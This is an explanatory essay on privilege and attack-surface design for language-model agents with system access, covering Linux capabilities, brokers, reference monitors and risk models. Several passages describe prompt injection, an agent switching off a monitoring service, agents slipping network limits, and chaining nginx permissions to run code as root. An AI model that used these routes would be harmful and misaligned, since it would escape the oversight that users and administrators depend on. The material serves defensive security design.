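# Privilege and attack-surface design for language-model agents with system-level access

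## Privilege, attack surface and agents that act on a computer

A language-model agent is a program that sends a task to a language model, carries out the action specified in the reply and returns the result to the model, repeating this until the task ends. Some agents have system-level access, which means they run shell commands, change system settings or load code into the core of the operating system. These actions often need privilege, the right to perform operations that the system denies to ordinary programs. An agent with extensive privilege can do serious damage, so designers often give it a small privileged interface instead. This is a short set of calls that let the agent trigger privileged operations and that people or tools can check. Most of the ideas for judging such a design date from the 1970s, when engineers were trying to stop users of shared computers from accessing each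 other's files.

### The kernel, root and the pieces of root's power

An operating system protects itself with help from the processor. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the simplest form of this arrangement. The processor holds a privileged state bit, which must be on for a program to change the register that controls which part of memory a program can access. Only one program, the supervisor, runs with the bit on. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that simultaneously transfers control to the supervisor, at an entry point the supervisor's designers chose, so the ordinary program never runs its own code with the bit on.

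Engineers now usually call the supervisor the kernel, and a request from an ordinary program to the kernel is a system call. Programs need system calls to affect nearly anything outside their own memory. According to the Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* page, programs usually make these calls through thin wrapper functions in a library. The page lists several hundred calls, including `connect` (open a connection to another program or machine), `kill` (send a signal to a running program, often to stop it), `execve` (run a program) and `init_module` (load code into the kernel).

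On each system call, the kernel checks whether to allow the request from the running program, or process. In traditional Unix systems, the result depends heavily on which account the process runs under. According to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page, processes run by the root account, which has user ID 0, bypass all the kernel's permission checks, while other processes face checks based on their user and group. This scheme is crude, because a web server that runs as root to open a low-numbered network port can also erase the disk.

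Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's power into units called capabilities, which a process can hold separately. CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE lets a process bind to low-numbered ports, CAP_KILL lets it send signals to other users' processes, and CAP_SYS_MODULE lets it load and unload kernel modules. An attacker who takes over a program with one or two capabilities should be able to do less than one who takes over a program running as root.

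Linux divides root's privileges into capabilities, but these vary widely in scope. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers mounting file systems, setting the machine's name and dozens of other operations, and the Linux manual describes it as plausibly "the new root". The same page advises kernel developers against creating single-use capabilities, partly to keep the set manageable and partly because it has room for only 64. No capability lets a program restart one particular service and nothing else, so an administrator who wants to grant only that right needs another program to enforce the restriction.

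### From a line of model output to a system call

A language model produces text and cannot call the kernel directly. The program around it, which developers often call the harness, does that. The harness gives the model a description of the available tools. The model outputs structured text that names a tool and its arguments, and the harness parses this text and runs the tool. If the tool is a shell, which runs typed commands, the argument can be any command.

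The kernel receives a system call from a process with a user ID, and nothing in the call shows whether a person typed the command or a model generated it. The call runs with the rights of the account that the harness runs under, which in practice is usually the user's own account with all its rights. Saltzer and Schroeder use "principal" to mean the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore the unit of accountability. In this sense, a user and that user's agent are one principal on an ordinary Linux machine.

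Suppose a user types "restart the web server" to an agent on a machine that runs nginx, a common web server. The harness sends the sentence to the model, and the model returns a call to the shell tool with the command `systemctl restart nginx`. The harness starts a new process, which calls `execve` to run `systemctl`, still under the user's ID. `systemctl` then uses calls such as `connect` and `sendmsg` to pass a message to systemd, the first process on most Linux machines, which runs as root and starts and stops services. `systemctl` cannot restart the server by itself because the server's main process normally runs as root, so the kernel would block a signal sent under the user's ID.

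Systemd then checks whether this user may restart this service. For requests from unprivileged processes, it gets that decision from polkit, a separate authorization service. Systemd's default policy requires an administrator to authenticate before a service can be managed, so the agent's command either brings up a password prompt or fails. An administrator can loosen this policy with a rule. In a change to systemd's *core*, the developers began passing polkit the service's name and the verb ("restart", "stop" and so on), and they gave a sample rule that lets a user named alice manage one service. If polkit authorizes the request, systemd uses its own privilege to stop the old server process and start a new one.

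In this exchange systemd is a broker, a separate program that holds the privilege and, at the agent's request, performs only the operations the rule allows. The sample rule tests the user and the service but not the verb, so alice, or an agent running as alice, could also stop the service without restarting it or change its properties. An administrator who wanted to permit only restarts would have to add a test for the verb. If the user runs the agent as root to avoid password prompts, the restart succeeds without a prompt, and so does nearly every other command the model produces.

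### A user's shell, root, and code in the kernel

"System access" can mean different things. An agent with a user's shell can do serious harm without elevated privileges. It can read, alter and delete whatever the user can, including source code and saved passwords, and it can usually send copies over the network. The kernel checks each system call and allows it because the user has the right to make it.

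An agent with root access can also reach other users' files, the accounts, the firewall and the logs. A root process still works through system calls, so a mechanism inside the kernel can record the process's actions, and can refuse some of them if the administrator has removed particular capabilities.

Code running in the kernel has no such layer beneath it. It runs with the privileged state bit on and can rewrite the checks themselves. Root can often get code into the kernel with a single call, since it can normally load a module. An administrator who wants to keep a root process out of the kernel has to withhold CAP_SYS_MODULE and less obvious capabilities such as CAP_SYS_RAWIO, which permits opening the machine's memory as a file, and CAP_SYS_BOOT, which permits loading a replacement kernel. Linux also has a more restricted way to run code in the kernel, called eBPF. A process submits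 small programs, and a kernel component called the eBPF verifier checks them before they run. SchedCP, a system in which language-model agents write scheduling policies for Linux, uses eBPF.

### Attack surface and the trusted computing base

A system's attack surface is everything that an untrusted party can call, feed data to or read from, so it depends on who that party is. If a designer distrusts the agent, the machine's attack surface includes every system call the agent can make and every broker that accepts its requests. If the designer trusts the agent but distrusts strangers on the internet, the surface includes every web page, email and log file the agent reads. A design can shrink one of these surfaces without changing the other. For example, an agent that may only restart the web server still reads the server's logs, where any visitor to the site can insert text.

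The trusted computing base, or TCB, is the hardware and software whose failure can break the security policy. "Trusted" here means that the policy depends on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy. For the rule about alice, the TCB includes the processor, the kernel, systemd, polkit and the file that holds the rule. The agent is outside the TCB as long as it runs as alice, because no model output can make it restart a service that the rule does not cover unless one of those parts fails. If the same agent runs as root, the harness and the model join the TCB, because one bad line of output is then enough to break the policy. Nobody knows how to review a large language model the way a reviewer can check a rule file, which takes about a minute.

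### Anderson's three criteria

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) summarizes the work of a United States Air Force panel on shared computers, which produced an idea for keeping the security-critical part of a system small. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine. The panel concentrated on the malicious user, someone with legitimate access who can write and run any program. Commercial systems had no adequate defense against such a user because their designers had assumed a benign environment and built controls to contain accidents. An agent with a shell resembles this user in the two respects that matter, since it has legitimate access and can write programs.

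The panel's proposal was the reference monitor, a check that every access passes through. It compares each reference to a program, file or device with a list of what the requesting user or program may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each party that makes requests, a column for each thing it might access, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson set three criteria for the mechanism that does the checking:

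- It must be tamperproof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs run with the check suspended, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other criteria themselves.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise there is no basis for believing that it works in every case.

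A commercial system of the day, GCOS III on a Honeywell machine, failed all three. Its hardware confined each program to its own region of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring, but programs had to go through the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended. One could reply that the supervisor was itself the checking mechanism. In that case the mechanism, with its supporting software, came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for complete analysis. As for tampering, several teams had already broken in. (A current Linux kernel is far larger than GCOS III, so the size objection has grown stronger with time.)

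Anderson was also skeptical of break-in exercises, which can reveal a flaw but can't show that a system is secure when the team fails to get in. He therefore emphasized keeping the mechanism small enough to reason about every case. The concept has acknowledged gaps, since it assumes working hardware, physical security, protected communications and positive identification of every user. The last assumption is awkward for agents because the kernel can identify the account that issues a command but not whose wishes the command serves.

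### Four of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles because no one knew how to build a large system without flaws. Four of them apply most directly to privileged interfaces.

Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. This matters for security because an error that opens an unwanted access path will not show up in normal use, since normal users do not try improper paths. Someone has to find it by line-by-line inspection, which works only when the design is small.

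Least privilege means that every program and user should hold only the rights that the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident and shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused a given right.

Complete mediation means checking that every access to every object is authorized. The principle applies during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Under this principle, reusing an earlier approval to save time is suspect, because the authority may have changed since.

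Open design means that protection must not depend on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works. Secrets belong in keys and passwords, which are easier to guard and replace, and outsiders can then review the rest. Open design also has a practical justification for agents, because an agent with a shell can often read the interface's source code on the machine where it runs.

Saltzer and Schroeder regarded the principles as warnings, so a violation calls for careful review but does not by itself condemn a design. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue for applying the principles to agents and sketch a framework, AgentSandbox, that does so. In AgentSandbox, a long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and never communicates with outside services. For each task, it gives a minimal set of data to a temporary agent, which the system discards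 afterwards. Filters examine incoming and outgoing messages. The framework mainly protects personal data, so it illustrates least privilege and complete mediation more than it helps with kernel operations.

### Mistakes, injected instructions and deliberate overreach

An agent's harmful command can have one of three origins, each placing different demands on the interface. The simplest is a mistake. For example, a user asks the agent to restart the web server, and it restarts the wrong one or deletes a configuration file it mistook for a leftover. Zhang and colleagues list ambiguous requests in ordinary language as one of the persistent difficulties in securing agents. Mistakes are undirected, and permission checks stop many of them by chance.

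Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes it follow instructions its user did not give. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a trip to Paris, and a compromised flight-search tool adds to its results an instruction to authorize a $500 payment to an attacker. They trace the weakness to the way computers store code and data in the same memory, which has long allowed attackers to pass off data as code. The distinction is even less clear in a language model, because the same text can serve as information or as an instruction. Injected instructions differ from mistakes because an attacker can study the interface in advance and target its weakest call.

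An agent may also knowingly exceed a limit stated in its input, without any outsider interfering. For instance, it may switch off a monitoring service that slows down its task, despite being told not to. "Knowingly" here means that the agent's behavior takes account of the limit and works around it, which need not imply anything about consciousness. Such an agent can try one call after another and learn from each refusal.

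Defenses differ in which of these threats they cover. Filtering the agent's input helps against injection but does little about the others. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user's own agent is benign, so their model does not cover deliberate overreach. A permission check in the kernel or in a broker applies regardless of where a command came from, but it stops only the commands its rules forbid.

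### The confused deputy

An access check can work as designed and still let the wrong party through. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory, SYSX, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had given the compiler a license to write files in SYSX so that it could record usage statistics there. The billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system permitted the write because the compiler held the license, and the billing records were lost.

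The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. A confused deputy is a program that is led in this way to use its own rights for someone who lacks them. Hardy found no line of code to blame, because the output routine was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the compiler received its license. Making the compiler check for the billing file's name would not have helped much, since SYSX held other sensitive files and might gain more. Tymshare added a system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using, but soon had applications that needed more than two.

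His preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and authorizes its use. This older sense of the word is unrelated to Linux capabilities. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and a user without a ticket for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

A broker has the same vulnerability whenever it accepts a name from an agent and acts on it with root privileges. The agent is also a deputy, and it is harder to fix than Hardy's compiler, which had separate routines for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could give each the proper authority. A language model receives its user's request and a stranger's web page as one sequence of text, and the tool call it produces doesn't reliably show which of them prompted it.

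## Why a smaller, checkable interface should be safer, and what that assumes

A broker can check every request correctly and still act for the wrong party, as Hardy's compiler did. Even so, designers have good reasons to give an agent a broker with a few calls instead of a root shell, but those reasons depend on assumptions that often fail in practice.

### The argument

Suppose a designer takes away an agent's root shell and puts the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. The only way out is a message channel to a broker that restarts the web server. The agent's reachable code is the trusted code that its permitted calls can trigger. This change shrinks it from most of the operating system to the sandbox's checks, the broker and whatever the broker calls. Programmers make mistakes at some rate per line, so less reachable code should contain fewer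 flaws for the agent to exploit.

A small interface is also easier to check. A reviewer can read a broker of a few hundred lines, test each call with unusual arguments and write down exactly what each one may do. Nobody can do this for a root shell, which accepts any command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that designers can safely tighten explicit rules, because removing a permission never allows something the rules already forbade, provided the rules keep their meaning and the enforcement works. Retraining a model gives no such assurance, since fixing one behavior can disturb another.

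Finally, a checked boundary limits harm even when the model behaves badly, because the broker applies its rules to every request, whatever prompted it. The designer has to know what the boundary allows but does not have to predict what the model will try.

### A simple model of the risk

A short formula puts numbers on the argument. Let R be the reachable code in thousands of lines, d the number of defects per thousand lines and e the share of defects that an attacker can exploit. The expected number of exploitable flaws is then R·d·e. If flaws occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and the chance of having none is exp(−R·d·e). The chance of at least one exploitable flaw is therefore:

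1 − exp(−R·d·e)

With illustrative values of d = 0.5 and e = 0.01, there is one defect in every 2,000 lines, and an attacker can exploit one defect in a hundred. An interface that reaches two million lines (R = 2,000) would have ten expected exploitable flaws, and the chance of at least one would be nearly 1. An interface that reaches 20,000 lines (R = 20) would have 0.1 expected exploitable flaws, and the chance of at least one would be about 0.095.

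The agent can also do harm through calls the interface permits, such as restarting the web server while customers are paying. Suppose this happens with probability 0.001 per task. Over 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one such harm is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 0.63. Even with the small interface, the chance of harm by either route is then 1 − (1 − 0.095)(1 − 0.63), or about 0.67.

| Reachable code (thousands of lines) | Harm per task through permitted calls | Chance of an exploitable flaw | Chance of harm through permitted calls | Total |
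|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.001 | over 0.999 | 0.63 | over 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.18 |

Once the interface is small, shrinking the code another tenfold barely changes the total, but making the permitted calls ten times less harmful reduces it from 0.67 to 0.18.

In this simplified model, a flaw counts as harm even if nobody finds it, and flaws don't cluster. Every harm also has the same weight, although an attacker who controls the kernel can do far more damage than an ill-timed restart. A designer might reasonably accept a 0.67 chance of minor trouble to avoid a near-certain route to full control.

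### What critical Linux vulnerabilities suggest

Operating-system research offers some evidence about the benefit of reducing the amount of trusted code. Linux is a monolithic kernel, so its file systems, network code and device drivers run with full privilege. A microkernel runs as little code as possible with full privilege and moves the rest into separate processes with limited rights. In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) examined how a microkernel design would have affected Linux's worst vulnerabilities.

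They took all 115 Linux entries in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list that had a critical severity score (9.0 or more out of 10) as of late 2017. For comparison, they imagined an operating system with all of Linux's functions, built on seL4, a microkernel with a mathematical proof of correctness. They also imagined a bug-free application running on it that needs the network, file storage and the screen. For each vulnerability, they assumed the worst effect its description allowed and asked whether an attacker could still read or alter the application's data, or stop the application from working. Two authors rated each case independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three entries contained too little information to classify, which left 112.

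| Outcome under the microkernel design | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by the microkernel structure | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated only if the microkernel is also verified | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but an attacker can still read or alter data | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

A verified microkernel would eliminate 40% of the vulnerabilities, and 96% would fall below critical severity. One eliminated flaw was in a driver for wireless USB devices. On Linux, an attacker could send the driver a crafted packet and possibly run code with kernel privileges. On a microkernel, the same attacker would control only the driver, which the application does not use. One of the five unaffected flaws let an attacker rewrite a phone's firmware through its touchscreen driver and take control before any kernel started.

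The 96% figure should be read with caution because it includes the 43 flaws that still expose the application's data. It also assumes a best-case application, which trusts the surrounding services as little as possible and encrypts what it stores. Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, which doesn't cover errors of judgment. They also had a stake in the answer. In *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), a blog post about the study, Heiser says that he has spent about 25 years improving microkernels and that he did the analysis with two undergraduates. The raters knew which answers would favor microkernels, and nobody built or attacked the imagined system.

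The study also counts only Linux's existing flaws, not those the new structure would create. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (2022) argues that splitting a program into compartments creates new classes of vulnerability where the compartments exchange data, and that almost all modern tools for splitting programs neglect them. The 40% is therefore better read as an estimate of existing flaws removed than as a net reduction.

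Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, adds a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code and reports about ten critical Linux exploits a year. At his bug rate, with e still at 0.01, the illustrative 20,000-line interface has a 0.18 to 0.45 chance of containing an exploitable flaw, instead of 0.095. He concedes that small size is not enough, since the commercial microkernel systems QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx have all had critical vulnerabilities. But small size makes proof more practical, because verification effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification half as long takes about a quarter of the work.

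### Six premises

A small interface makes a real agent safer to the extent that six premises hold:

1. Every effect that the agent can have passes through the interface.
2. Less code means fewer flaws.
3. A few calls allow only a few effects.
4. Someone audits the parts that are small enough to audit, and does so against the right specification.
5. Nothing behind the interface lends the agent wider power than the designer intended.
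6. The flaws that remain cost more to find than an attacker will spend.

### Routes around the interface

If a designer writes a 300-line broker but still leaves the agent an ordinary user's shell, the agent can make most of Linux's several hundred system calls and reach the kernel code behind them. R is then in the thousands again, and the broker has barely reduced it.

*Kairos* (2026), a design for controlling agents at the edge of an isolated environment, describes what is needed to close these routes. It treats the model, its tools, its memory and every process it starts as one unit that may be fully hostile. A monitor checks every effect that leaves the environment, and no effect becomes irreversible until the monitor releases it. *Kairos* still has to assume that the host machine and the monitor work correctly. It also assumes that the model provider does not collude with an attacker,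 because the agent needs a connection to the model and *Kairos* treats that connection as internal.

Organizations that already run agents may find such isolation hard to achieve. The guarantees in *AgentKernel* (2026), an operating-system design for agents, hold only if agents can reach models, tools and storage solely through its three adapters. But agents may hold passwords from earlier work or have direct access to files. They may also get around network restrictions through a shared service, as OpenAI's agents did with a package registry.

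### Code size and the number of flaws

The formula assumes that flaws grow in proportion to code, and most of the evidence roughly agrees. *Power-laws and the Conservation of Information in discrete token systems* (2012) reviews earlier models of software defects and finds that in all of them, defects grow at least linearly with component size. The code-hosting company GitHub ran an automated checker on five years of changes to several thousand popular projects. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) reports that a line of code written in 2020 was as likely to introduce a potential vulnerability as one written in 2016. The checker's alerts were not confirmed flaws, but they give no sign that programmers are getting better at avoiding flaws.

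*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) examined four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and found about one CVE for every thousand lines added. The illustrative values above imply 0.005 exploitable flaws per thousand lines, which is 200 times lower. The comparison is loose, because not every CVE is exploitable and OpenSSL attracted unusual scrutiny in 2014 after Heartbleed, a serious flaw, was discovered.

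Saltzer and Schroeder asked for designs that are simple as well as small, but the evidence for simplicity is weaker than the evidence for small size. *On the Relationship between Software Complexity and Security* (2020) reviews studies that disagree. One found that complexity and vulnerabilities rose together across 52 releases of the Firefox browser, while another found no significant connection. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) measured the structure of human-written and AI-generated code. After adjustment for length, no overall measure correlated with vulnerability counts more strongly than 0.21. Line count is a crude measure, but these results suggest that adding the obvious measures of complexity improves it little.

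Counts of known flaws also depend on how hard people look for them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, the number of CVEs fixed in each Linux release rose from about 500 to more than 1,500, mainly because people began searching the code with AI tools. Many of the new findings were minor. An estimate of d based on CVE counts therefore partly measures search effort.

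Some engineers think that a small enough system doesn't need formal proof. In *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, a message to a security mailing list, Gutmann (2026) argues that a ceiling-fan controller needs only software so basic that "there's nothing there to attack", not Linux or a formally proved kernel. He thinks that not having a shell is probably the biggest single gain in device security. The same reasoning favors leaving a call out of an agent's interface over adding it with careful restrictions.

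### What a few calls can do

The number of calls in an interface is a poor measure of what it allows, because a single call may run any shell command. Narrower calls can also allow more than they appear to. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the coding agent Claude Code, which could run the network-testing command `ping` without approval. The attacker's instructions led the agent to put stolen data into the name of the machine to test, and looking up that name sent the data out.

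An agent's reachable effects are the changes and disclosures that its permitted calls can cause, singly or together. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents under explicit permissions, includes in its threat model an attacker who leads the model to combine actions that look plausible individually but are dangerous together. For example, an agent might have permission to edit nginx's configuration and restart nginx. Each permission seems modest, but the configuration can name a module for the server to load, and the server's main process normally loads it as root. If the agent can also save a file where nginx can read it, the agent can run its own code as root.

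Reviewers can miss such cases because the number of possible sequences grows much faster than the number of calls. Reviewing each call in a ten-call interface separately covers ten cases, but the interface allows 100,000 different sequences of five calls, even without counting the possible arguments.

The nginx example also shows how an agent can use the privileges of a program behind the interface. Research on kernel isolation has met the same problem. *BULKHEAD* (2024), a design that confines kernel modules to compartments, notes that most earlier work isolates in one direction only. A confined module can't write directly to the rest of the kernel, but the kernel still acts on whatever the module passes to it and so becomes a confused deputy. *SoK* (2024), a survey of ways to isolate device drivers, finds that most of them do not address this kind of misuse. A broker's designer therefore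 has to limit the broker's own rights as well as the agent's calls.

### Audits and specifications

Anderson wanted a security mechanism small enough for complete analysis, but someone still has to do that analysis well. The AI company Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug that reviewers had missed in OpenBSD, an operating system known primarily for its security.

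An audit also needs a specification, a statement of what the code should do. Heiser points out that nobody can prove a specification has all the properties people expect, because those expectations are informal. For example, an auditor could confirm that the sample rule for alice works as written, even if the administrator meant it to allow only restarts.

The permissions an agent needs are harder to list in advance than those of a phone app. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer knows what it needs. A user gives an agent a new task each time, in ordinary language that often leaves details out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating such requests into formal rules as an open research problem. Because ordinary language is ambiguous, any automatic check that the rules match the request can itself be wrong.

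### The price of the remaining flaws

An interface with a few undiscovered flaws may still be safe if finding them takes an expert several months. AI models have weakened this assumption. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran a group of AI agents on the latest Linux kernel in mid-October 2026. The agents first selected the security-relevant code that users with few privileges can reach, about 7% of more than 40 million lines. They listed 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them. They then used 948 distinct flaws to write working exploits that give an ordinary user root access. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,279 per exploit. An earlier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had produced 24 such exploits, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

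These figures imply about 0.34 exploitable flaws per thousand lines in the selected code, nearly 70 times the illustrative 0.005. A 20,000-line interface with the same density would contain about seven such flaws, and the chance of at least one would be over 0.99. To bring that chance back to 0.095, the designer would have to cut the reachable code to about 300 lines.

The figures are OpenAI's own and come from a report that TechRadar likens to marketing. In an early run, human reviewers found that 20 of 200 claimed exploits had reached root through a flaw other than the assigned one, and OpenAI then added an independent check. Kernel developers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws by the end of the analysis, which suggests that those 61 were real. A carefully written broker may contain fewer flaws per line than the kernel. But even if the figures are much too high, an agent with an ordinary user's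 shell can reach kernel code in which a well-funded attacker can expect to find a way to root.

Some critics argue that a capable enough agent will break out of any system meant to confine it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that recent escapes exploited incomplete designs and do not show that containment is impossible. The reply is fair, but it does not estimate how many flaws a good design would leave. Cheap searches for flaws also help defenders, especially when the interface is small. At OpenAI's average cost per line searched, searching 20,000 lines would cost less than $10,000, so a designer could afford to repeat the search before every release.

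### Misusing authority the agent already has

Even if all six premises held, the argument would cover only an agent that exceeds its authority. An agent can also misuse its authority while staying within the rules, for example by restarting the web server at the busiest hour or sending a customer's file to a permitted recipient who should not have received that file. The 0.001 per task in the model above represents this misuse, and it does not depend on R.

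*Agent libOS* is explicit about this limit. It does not claim to prevent untrusted text from changing a model's plan, stop a trusted recipient from passing data on, or compensate for irreversible outside effects. A designer can narrow the authority, for example by allowing one restart an hour, but some risk remains as long as the permitted action can do harm at the wrong moment.

### A model inside the trusted computing base

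Designers sometimes try to close this gap with a second language model that judges whether a request fits the user's purpose. If the broker acts on that model's approval, the model becomes part of the TCB. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why this weakens the argument by comparing such a model with the processor's no-execute bit, which marks a region of memory as data and stops the processor from running anything stored there. Unlike such a model, the bit works every time, and engineers can build other defenses on it.

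If a model correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized requests and its errors are independent, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A real attacker could do better, because models work with continuous numerical representations, which lets optimization methods find inputs that look harmless but lead to a wrong decision. Nobody can prove that the model will always enforce the policy, though engineers can sometimes prove this for ordinary code. Christodorescu and colleagues add that an agent assigned to enforce the policy may try to evade it, since agents sometimes pursue a high score by means that their developers did not intend.

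Cryptography's guarantees are also probabilistic, but they rest on a stated assumption, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, that keeps an attacker's chance of success negligible. Christodorescu and colleagues find it unclear what the corresponding assumption for agents could be. The formula also can't be applied to a model, because its weights are not lines of code with a known defect rate.

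Researchers disagree about whether the agent's model belongs in the TCB. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights and standing instructions, even though it treats the model's output as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* excludes the model. The answer depends partly on the policy. The broker can enforce a policy that lets the agent restart only nginx even if the model is hostile, so the model is outside the TCB. But if the policy lets the agent restart nginx only when its user wants this, enforcement depends partly on the model's judgment unless the user confirms each request.

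*AgentKernel* has two language-model classifiers in its TCB and acknowledges this as a weakness. It proposes finding out whether the fixed checks would suffice without them. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest supplementing a model's decisions with reliable outside information, such as a record of which apps the user has installed, but they doubt that anyone can build provable defenses on a probabilistic TCB. A more modest option is to let the model refuse requests but never approve one that the fixed rules forbid. Its errors could then block useful work but not give the agent any authority that the rules withhold.

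## Measuring how much an agent can reach

A model that may only refuse requests is as safe as the fixed rules behind it, and writing good rules requires knowing what the agent can reach. An inventory of that access should start from the running process rather than the harness's tool list, because the kernel and other programs grant access based on the process and its account, whatever the tools are called.

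On Linux, an administrator can record the account and groups that the agent's process runs under, its capabilities, and the system calls its sandbox allows. The administrator can also list the commands the process may run through `sudo`, which runs commands under another account, usually root, and can be configured not to ask for a password. The record can also include the files the process can read or change, the passwords and keys in those files, the network addresses it can contact, and the local sockets through which it can send messages to other programs on the machine.

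There are at least four ways to turn this list into a measure of access:

- **Number of calls:** how many separate operations the agent can request.
- **Reachable code:** how much trusted code those calls can cause to run.
- **Reachable effects:** what changes and disclosures the calls can bring about, singly or together.
- **Service rights:** what the programs that the agent can contact are themselves able to do.

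The four measures often give different results. Docker, for example, runs software in containers, which are groups of processes that have their own view of files and the network but share the host machine's kernel. In a standard installation, Docker's background service runs as root. Giving an agent permission to contact that service adds one socket to the inventory, so a count of calls barely changes. But the agent can then tell the service to start a container with the host's entire disk mounted inside it, which effectively gives the agent root.

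### Damage potential against effort

Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing of Carnegie Mellon University developed a general metric for attack surface. They begin with a system's entry and exit points, where data comes in from outside or goes out. A resource belongs to the attack surface only if an attacker can use it through one of these points. They sort these resources into methods (the functions that receive or send data), channels (such as network sockets) and data (such as files that an attacker can write and the system later reads).

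Each resource then gets a ratio of damage potential to attacker effort. For a method, the damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights an attacker needs to call it. A function that runs as root and accepts calls from anyone has a high ratio. The metric adds up the ratios within each category and gives three totals:

(Σ damage/effort over methods, Σ damage/effort over channels, Σ damage/effort over data)

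One system can therefore have a larger total than another for methods but a smaller one for channels, and the analyst has to decide which matters more.

The metric works best for comparing similar systems, such as two versions of one program. For agents, it can give opposite answers depending on what the analyst counts as a method. Suppose code running with full privilege gets 5 points for damage, and any call the agent can already make gets 1 point for effort. An agent whose only tool is a root shell scores 5 on methods. An agent with three calls to a root broker scores 15, so it looks three times as exposed.

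If the analyst also counts system calls, the agent with the shell scores at least 1,500, because Linux has at least 300 system calls and all of them run kernel code. If the other agent's sandbox allows 20 system calls, that agent scores 20 × 5 + 3 × 5 = 115. Counting system calls makes more sense here because a shell command can trigger any of them. But the metric scores each call separately, so it misses harm that comes only from a combination of calls.

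### Kernel code that runs

James Bottomley, a Linux kernel developer who worked at IBM, proposed measuring reachable code directly. His *Containers and Cloud Security* distinguishes two kinds of exposure on a shared cloud computer. The vertical attack profile covers all the code between a customer's application and the hardware. The horizontal attack profile covers flaws that let one customer's software break into the host or another customer's system. A sandboxed agent is in much the same position as a customer's software, so the horizontal profile is the relevant measure.

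In *Measuring the Horizontal Attack Profile of Nabla Containers*, Bottomley estimates it as:

horizontal attack profile = bug density × distinct kernel code traversed

This is close to R·d in the earlier risk model, without the factor for exploitability. He assumes that bug density is the same throughout the kernel, so only the amount of code matters in a comparison. His team ran a database and two web applications until the programs stopped reaching new kernel code. They used ftrace, a Linux tracing tool, to record which kernel functions ran, then added up the lines in those functions. They counted all of a function's lines even if only a few had run.

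The team compared four ways of running containers. Docker lets the application call the host kernel directly. Kata Containers gives each container a small virtual machine with its own kernel. gVisor, from Google, handles most of the application's system calls in a substitute kernel written in Go. Nabla, from IBM, builds most operating-system functions into the application's process and needed only eight to ten system calls in these tests.

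*Measuring container security* (Edge, 2018), a report on a talk by Bottomley, compares Docker, Kata, gVisor and Nabla by the number of kernel functions each used. It reports that Docker was only about 10–30% worse than Kata, although supporters of virtual machines had claimed that containers were hundreds of times less secure. gVisor did about as badly as Docker or worse, which Bottomley blamed on the large number of system calls that Go's runtime makes. Nabla used the fewest kernel functions in every test, and less than half as many as Kata on one of the web applications.

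These results describe well-behaved programs. Bottomley acknowledges that a malicious program could make many system calls that the application never uses, but he argues that a seccomp filter, which makes the Linux kernel refuse chosen system calls from a process, can prevent this. In a comment on the post, Robert O'Callahan, the lead developer of a debugger that relies on seccomp, objected that such a filter can't check the file name passed to `open`. The name is in the program's memory, which the filter can't read, and even if it could, another thread could change the name after the check. A process that is allowed to open files could therefore reach kernel code that never ran in the test, unless something else restricts which files it can access.

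This objection is especially serious for agents. A web server mostly repeats the same operations, so a long enough test covers most of its normal behavior. But an agent with a shell may run a program tomorrow that it has never run before, and a trace of today's tasks provides little information about that program.

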